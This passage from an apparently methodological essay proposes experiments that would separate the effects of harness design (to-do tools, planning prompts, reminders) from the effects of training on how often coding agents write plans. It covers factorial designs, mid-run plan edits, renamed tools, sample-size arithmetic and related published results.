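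Planning tools also affect comparisons between models. Someone who gives the same task to Opus 4.7 and a newer model in an unmodified copy of Claude Code will probably see a list only from Opus 4.7, and may conclude that the newer model plans less or that it works more efficiently. If Opus 4.7 took 55 turns and the newer model took 40, the 15 Task calls for a single five-item list could account for the whole difference.

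## Experiments that would separate harness from training

None of the ablations or product changes described so far gives all four planning rates for one model. An experiment could measure all four by running several checkpoints of the same model in several versions of the same harness, on the same tasks. No published study of coding agents seems to have done this, but researchers have already built most of the parts it needs, and a university group could afford a small version.

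### Crossing checkpoints with harnesses

Suppose a developer has saved a checkpoint of a model after each of three training stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Consecutive checkpoints differ by one stage. Each checkpoint attempts every task in six versions of the harness.

| Version | What the harness adds | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
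| Bare | Nothing | Bare, at another checkpoint | Effect of training on unprompted planning |
| Tool only | A to-do tool with a neutral description | Bare | Effect of having the tool |
| Prompt only | A planning prompt | Bare | Effect of a request for a plan |
| Tool and prompt | Both | Prompt only | What the tool adds to a request |
| Full | Both, plus reminders | Tool and prompt | Effect of the reminders |
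| Placebo | A tool for notes unrelated to plans | Tool only | Whether any extra tool would do as well |

The bare version should give the agent less guidance than the planning-off setting of Fan and colleagues, whose base prompt kept a general workflow. The no-plan prompt from Liu and colleagues is a better starting point because it asks only for changes that satisfy the issue. The bare version should also omit any message about reconsidering a plan and any summary prompt with a heading for next steps.

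A to-do tool is hard to make neutral. Even if the description is as plain as "Stores a list of items", a name like `update_plan` or a status called "pending" is already a hint to plan. The tool-only version therefore measures the effect of a tool that looks suited to planning but comes with no instruction to use it.

The placebo tool could store facts about the repository, each marked "checked" or "unchecked", with the same number of fields as the to-do tool. Some models may write plans in it anyway, and those should count as plans. The full version should have its own placebo, with matching instructions and reminders. That comparison would help explain why planning kept Fan and colleagues' 30B model working for longer. If reminders about unchecked facts had the same effect, the content of the plan was not the cause.

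Using several versions can separate the three things, described earlier, that training might strengthen. For each one, the table shows where planning should become more common, assuming the tool is the one the model trained with.

| What training strengthened | Bare | Tool only | Prompt only | Tool and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency to plan | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Response to requests for a plan | No change | No change | Rises | Rises |
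| Habit with one to-do tool | No change | Rises | No change | Rises |

Training may well strengthen more than one of these, so the sizes of the increases matter too. Log-odds are better than percentages for comparing them because of the ceiling on percentages noted earlier. In log-odds, a rise from 5% to 12% is about as large as one from 50% to 73%.

An increase in the prompt-only version could still come from better instruction-following in general. A simple control is to add an unrelated instruction, such as writing a one-line comment before every command. If reinforcement learning increases compliance with both instructions by similar amounts, the model has probably not learned anything specific to planning.

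### Anthropic's "think" tool

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (20 March 2025) reports an experiment that partly separates a tool from its prompt, although the tool was for reasoning in general. Claude can call it to write down a thought between other actions. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, reproduces the definition, which has a single text field, and remarks that the tool "does nothing at all". Like a to-do tool, it only records what the model writes.

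Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations in which the model must follow a company's policies. On the airline tasks, Anthropic compared a baseline, extended thinking (in which the model reasons before responding), the think tool alone, and the think tool with a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about requests. The baseline scored 0.370 and the tool with the prompt scored 0.570. The tool alone did better than the baseline and about as well as extended thinking, but clearly worse than the tool with the prompt.

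The experiment lacks an arm with the optimized prompt but without the tool. The examples in the prompt might have helped just as much if Claude had reasoned in an ordinary message or in extended thinking, in which case the tool contributed little to the best score. On the retail tasks, Claude scored 0.812 with the tool alone and 0.783 at baseline, but Anthropic reports no results with the optimized prompt for those tasks.

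Anthropic also added a version of the tool to its SWE-bench harness and compared 30 samples with the tool to 144 without. It reports an average improvement of 1.6% (p < 0.001) and an effect size of 1.47 standard deviations. If the 1.6% means percentage points, one standard deviation is about 1.1 points, which is typical of the variation between complete runs of the benchmark. Each sample was therefore probably a complete run, which would explain how such a small improvement could be highly significant.

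Anthropic also reports in the article that long or complex instructions about the tool worked better in the system prompt than in the tool's description. A planning experiment should therefore put the planning instructions in the system prompt in every version that includes them. Otherwise, a difference between "prompt only" and "tool and prompt" might come from the placement of the text.

In December 2025, Anthropic updated the article to recommend extended thinking over the think tool in most cases, on the grounds that extended thinking has similar benefits and is better integrated. If developers followed this advice, calls to the think tool would drop to zero while Claude went on reasoning in extended thinking. Plans could move there too, so a planning experiment should fix the reasoning settings or, better, vary them as another factor.

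### Training twice from one checkpoint

To isolate the effect of having a planning tool in the training harness, a developer would have to train two models from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, with the same tasks, rewards and number of updates. One model would train in a harness with the planning tool and the other in a harness without it. The developer would then test both models, and the checkpoint they started from, in both harnesses.

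In the earlier invented example, the model trained with the planning tool planned in 20% of runs in the bare harness, compared with 10% for the model trained without it. A gap like that would be the clearest evidence that training with a planning tool can teach a habit that persists without the tool.

The starting checkpoint should be one fine-tuned on example runs with few to-do lists. If it learned to make lists during fine-tuning, removing the tool from reinforcement learning would not show how the habit began. A third training run, with the placebo tool, would show whether any extra tool has the same effect.

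The developer needs to train several models of each kind, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that plan at different rates. Testing each model on thousands of tasks doesn't reduce this variation between runs. Suppose the rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three models of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2/3), or about 4.1 points, and a 10-point difference would fall just short of significance. With five of each kind, the standard error is about 3.2 points and the same difference would be significant.

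Ten reinforcement learning runs on a frontier model would be very expensive, but they might be feasible with a small model. Paglieri and colleagues came fairly close to this design in their Crafter experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, but they never tested each copy with the other's prompt.

### What to measure

The main outcome is the share of runs that contain a written plan, as defined earlier, in any channel. Channels include valid and invalid tool calls, ordinary messages, readable reasoning, notes files, code comments and summaries of earlier context. Reporting the rate for each channel as well as the total would show whether plans moved from one channel to another.

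Whoever labels the runs shouldn't know which checkpoint or harness they came from. Removing tool names before labelling would help, because a person or model that sees `update_plan` in a log is likely to conclude that the agent planned.

When a commercial model's reasoning is hidden, researchers can still test indirectly whether it contains plans by varying how much the model is allowed to reason. If the model plans in its reasoning when it has no to-do tool, a tight limit on reasoning should hurt its performance more without the tool than with it. The test is imperfect because reasoning serves many purposes besides planning, and a to-do list may also compensate for losing some of those.

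The order in which an agent works is a useful second outcome, and Liu and colleagues' order score is one way to measure it. Some tasks should make the usual order wrong or include an early step that is only useful later, such as taking the "before" screenshots in the spreadsheet task. Otherwise, a high score might reflect only habit.

Success and cost show whether planning is worth having. Cost comparisons can mislead because providers charge less for cached input, so whichever version runs second could be cheaper. Yang and colleagues found no documented way to turn off caching in Claude Code, Codex or the services behind them, so they priced all tokens at the uncached rate and adjusted for how much of each first prompt was already cached.

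To keep one run from affecting another, Yang and colleagues also gave every run a new configuration directory and discarded all file changes between versions. They reduced the repository's history to a single commit so that the agent couldn't look up the official fix. A planning experiment needs these precautions even more, since a notes file left from an earlier run could contain a plan.

### Editing the list during a run

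Liu and colleagues changed a plan that the harness supplied before the run began. A more direct test of whether a plan guides what the agent does is to change the agent's own list partway through the run. The researcher pauses the run just after the agent finishes an item and saves the files and the conversation. The researcher then resumes from that point once with the original list and once with each altered version.

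For example, the remaining items might be to update the docs and then add a test, and one altered version of the list swaps them. Neither step depends on the other, so either order is sensible. If the agent updates the docs first in 90% of continuations with the original list and 40% with the swapped one, the swap lowered that rate by 50 percentage points. A few dozen saved runs would be enough to detect an effect that large.

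Another version deletes an item from the plan. The item must not appear in the user's request, because the agent could get it from there. A good candidate is something the agent discovered during the run, such as a second file that needs the same fix. A control version rewords an item without changing its meaning, which shows how much the agent's actions vary when the plan's content stays the same.

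The researcher has to find every copy of the list. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the copy inserted before each turn is easy to edit, but the model's own calls to `update_plan` also leave complete lists in the history. An agent that sees two conflicting lists might follow the older one or stop to investigate. The model's reasoning may contain another copy, which an outsider can't edit if the provider encrypts the reasoning.

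If a researcher edits the agent's to-do list and the agent ignores the edit, the list may have had no influence, or the agent may have remembered the original. A change in behaviour is therefore more informative than no change, but it might only mean that the agent follows whatever the harness shows it. To learn about training, the researcher would compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. If the earlier, fine-tuned checkpoint follows an edited list as closely as the final one, reinforcement learning has probably not made the model rely more on its plans.

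### Renamed tools and unfamiliar interfaces

In the renamed-tool test, the to-do tool works exactly as before but has a different name and different fields. For example, `update_plan` might become `ledger_write`, with the statuses replaced by 0, 1 and 2. If the model stops making lists, it probably learned a habit tied to that particular tool. If it makes them about as often as before, the habit is more general.

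Renaming the planning tool could also make it harder to use, so the researcher should rename an ordinary tool, such as the file reader, in another version of the experiment. If the model struggles equally with both renamed tools, it has trouble with unfamiliar tools in general. Changing the name, the fields and the description one at a time would show which of them the model relies on.

The harness also has to tolerate mistakes, so that runs don't end early as the 30B model's did with bash alone. If the model calls a missing tool, the harness should return an error that lists the available tools and continue the run.

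Pretrained models are harder to test because many can't run the loop. They may continue the user's message instead of answering it, or write a tool call in the wrong format. One solution is to begin every checkpoint's prompt with the same few example runs, which show the format but contain no plans. This probably makes all the checkpoints plan less, but it treats them alike.

Another solution is to skip the loop and measure probabilities. The researcher gives each checkpoint the same opening of a run and calculates

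log π_θ(list | x) − log π_θ(direct action | x)

for several typical lists and several typical first actions of similar length. An increase from one checkpoint to the next means that training has made those lists more likely relative to going straight to work. This needs access to the model's probabilities, and it covers only the wordings that the researcher thought of, but it works even if the model could never finish a task.

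Runs that break down before the model could have planned should count as missing data. Suppose 30 of 100 runs fail this way and 10 of the other 70 contain a plan. The planning rate could then be anywhere from 10% to 40%. A rate of 50% after fine-tuning would be a clear increase, but 25% would not.

### How many runs it takes

The number of runs depends mostly on the outcome. Differences in success tend to be small, and researchers can measure them most efficiently by giving both versions of the harness the same tasks. Tasks with the same result in both versions say nothing about which is better. Let d be the share of tasks with different results, and δ the difference in success rates. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ), the formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, becomes

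N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²

With d = 0.20 and δ = 0.02, N is about 3,900 pairs of runs. The table gives some other cases.

| Tasks with different results | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 930 |

An assumption of 20% is realistic. In Liu and colleagues' three runs with the standard plan, two runs with the same setup gave different results on about 13% of issues for GPT-5 mini and 28% for DeepSeek-R1. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains how agreement between two models affects a test's power, and treats 80% power as the usual minimum. Kotawala warns that applying the usual adjustment for pairing to the output of some common calculators gives half the correct number.

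SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so 3,900 pairs would mean running the whole benchmark about eight times in each version. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on these tasks, and single-run success rates for the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that the power analysis by Bjarnason et al. found that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs would give almost exactly those numbers.

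Repeating the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance during a run. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) allows for several samples per question but still requires enough independent questions. Eight runs of SWE-bench Verified can therefore establish a difference on those 500 issues without showing that it would hold on others. Issues from the same project may also resemble one another. When Kotawala allowed for similar clustering by subject in another benchmark, the number of neighbouring ranks that the data couldn't separate rose from four to six out of nine.

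The interaction between training and the harness is harder to measure because it is a difference between two differences. If the two checkpoints attempt independent samples of tasks, the uncertainties add, and detecting a 2-point interaction takes about 7,850 pairs for each checkpoint, or 31,400 runs in total. At the costs Fan and colleagues report for SWE-bench issues, these runs would cost around $1,700 with Nemotron-3 30B and $89,000 with the 550B model. Using the same tasks for both checkpoints could reduce the number of runs if the harness tends to help both on the same tasks.

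Counting plans takes far fewer tasks than measuring success, because the effects could be far larger. Detecting the 20-point interaction in the invented prompt-driven model would take between 85 and 125 tasks per checkpoint. A study too small to give useful results on success could therefore still be large enough to answer the question about planning.

### What outsiders can do now

Claude Code's opt-in setting lets anyone compare a newer Claude model with and without the to-do tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, a second setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TASKS=0`, makes Claude Code provide TodoWrite instead of the four Task tools. This allows a rough version of the renamed-tool test, though the two interfaces also differ in how they work and probably in their instructions. Checking the list of tools in a running session first is worthwhile. In a TypeScript application, for instance,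 adding the setting carelessly replaces all the other environment variables, which could change more than the tools.

These comparisons show the effect of the harness on a finished model. They probably can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the text that comes with it, because outsiders don't control all of Claude Code's prompts. Codex is open source, so a researcher could change its prompts and keep the tool, or change the tool and keep the prompts. An open harness such as SWE-agent would also let a researcher run every version in the design.

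To study training as well, outsiders need an open model with checkpoints from different stages of training. One promising pair is Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding. Bjarnason and colleagues call DeepSWE-preview a fine-tuned variant, while its developers say they used only reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B had already been trained to follow instructions and reason, so comparing the two could show only what the later coding training changed.

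Bjarnason and colleagues have already run both models in two harnesses. One is R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview was trained in. The other is nano-agent, a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, so none of the models could have trained in it. At temperature 0, which makes a model's output least random, the average success rates fill a two-by-two table of models and harnesses.

| | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
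|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 20.4% | 19.2% |

The extra training appears to have raised the score by 4.0 points in the unfamiliar harness and lowered it by 3.1 points in the familiar one. But at the temperatures the models' developers recommend, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in R2E-Gym and Qwen3-32B scored 23.9%, a gain of 10.5 points. Sampling settings can therefore change whether training appears to raise or lower the score. Using the recommended settings seems fairer, but they differ between the two models (1.0 and 0.6), so the temperature changes along with the weights.

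These figures measure success but not planning. Bjarnason and colleagues link to their data, so a researcher could begin by counting written plans in the existing runs. The researcher would also need to check both harnesses' prompts for requests to plan, and could then do a new set of runs with a to-do tool added to nano-agent.

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are another option. The institute publishes checkpoints from the end of pretraining, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, so researchers can test each stage. The models' reinforcement learning has concentrated on mathematics, short coding problems and following instructions, so a null result might not apply to models trained on long coding tasks. A group with enough computing power could run the train-twice design itself, starting from one of the fine-tuned checkpoints.

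### What only developers can do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor could use earlier checkpoints of Claude, GPT and Composer and the models' full reasoning, neither of which outsiders have. They could also check whether their training data contains to-do lists and whether their training harnesses contain planning prompts.

The most useful result the company could publish is one model's planning rate before and after reinforcement learning, measured in both a bare harness and the company's own. The measurements would need to cover every channel, including hidden reasoning. A few hundred tasks would be enough to detect effects of 20 percentage points or more. The company would also need to publish the prompts and say whether the to-do tool was present during training. It could do this without releasing the weights or the reasoning itself.
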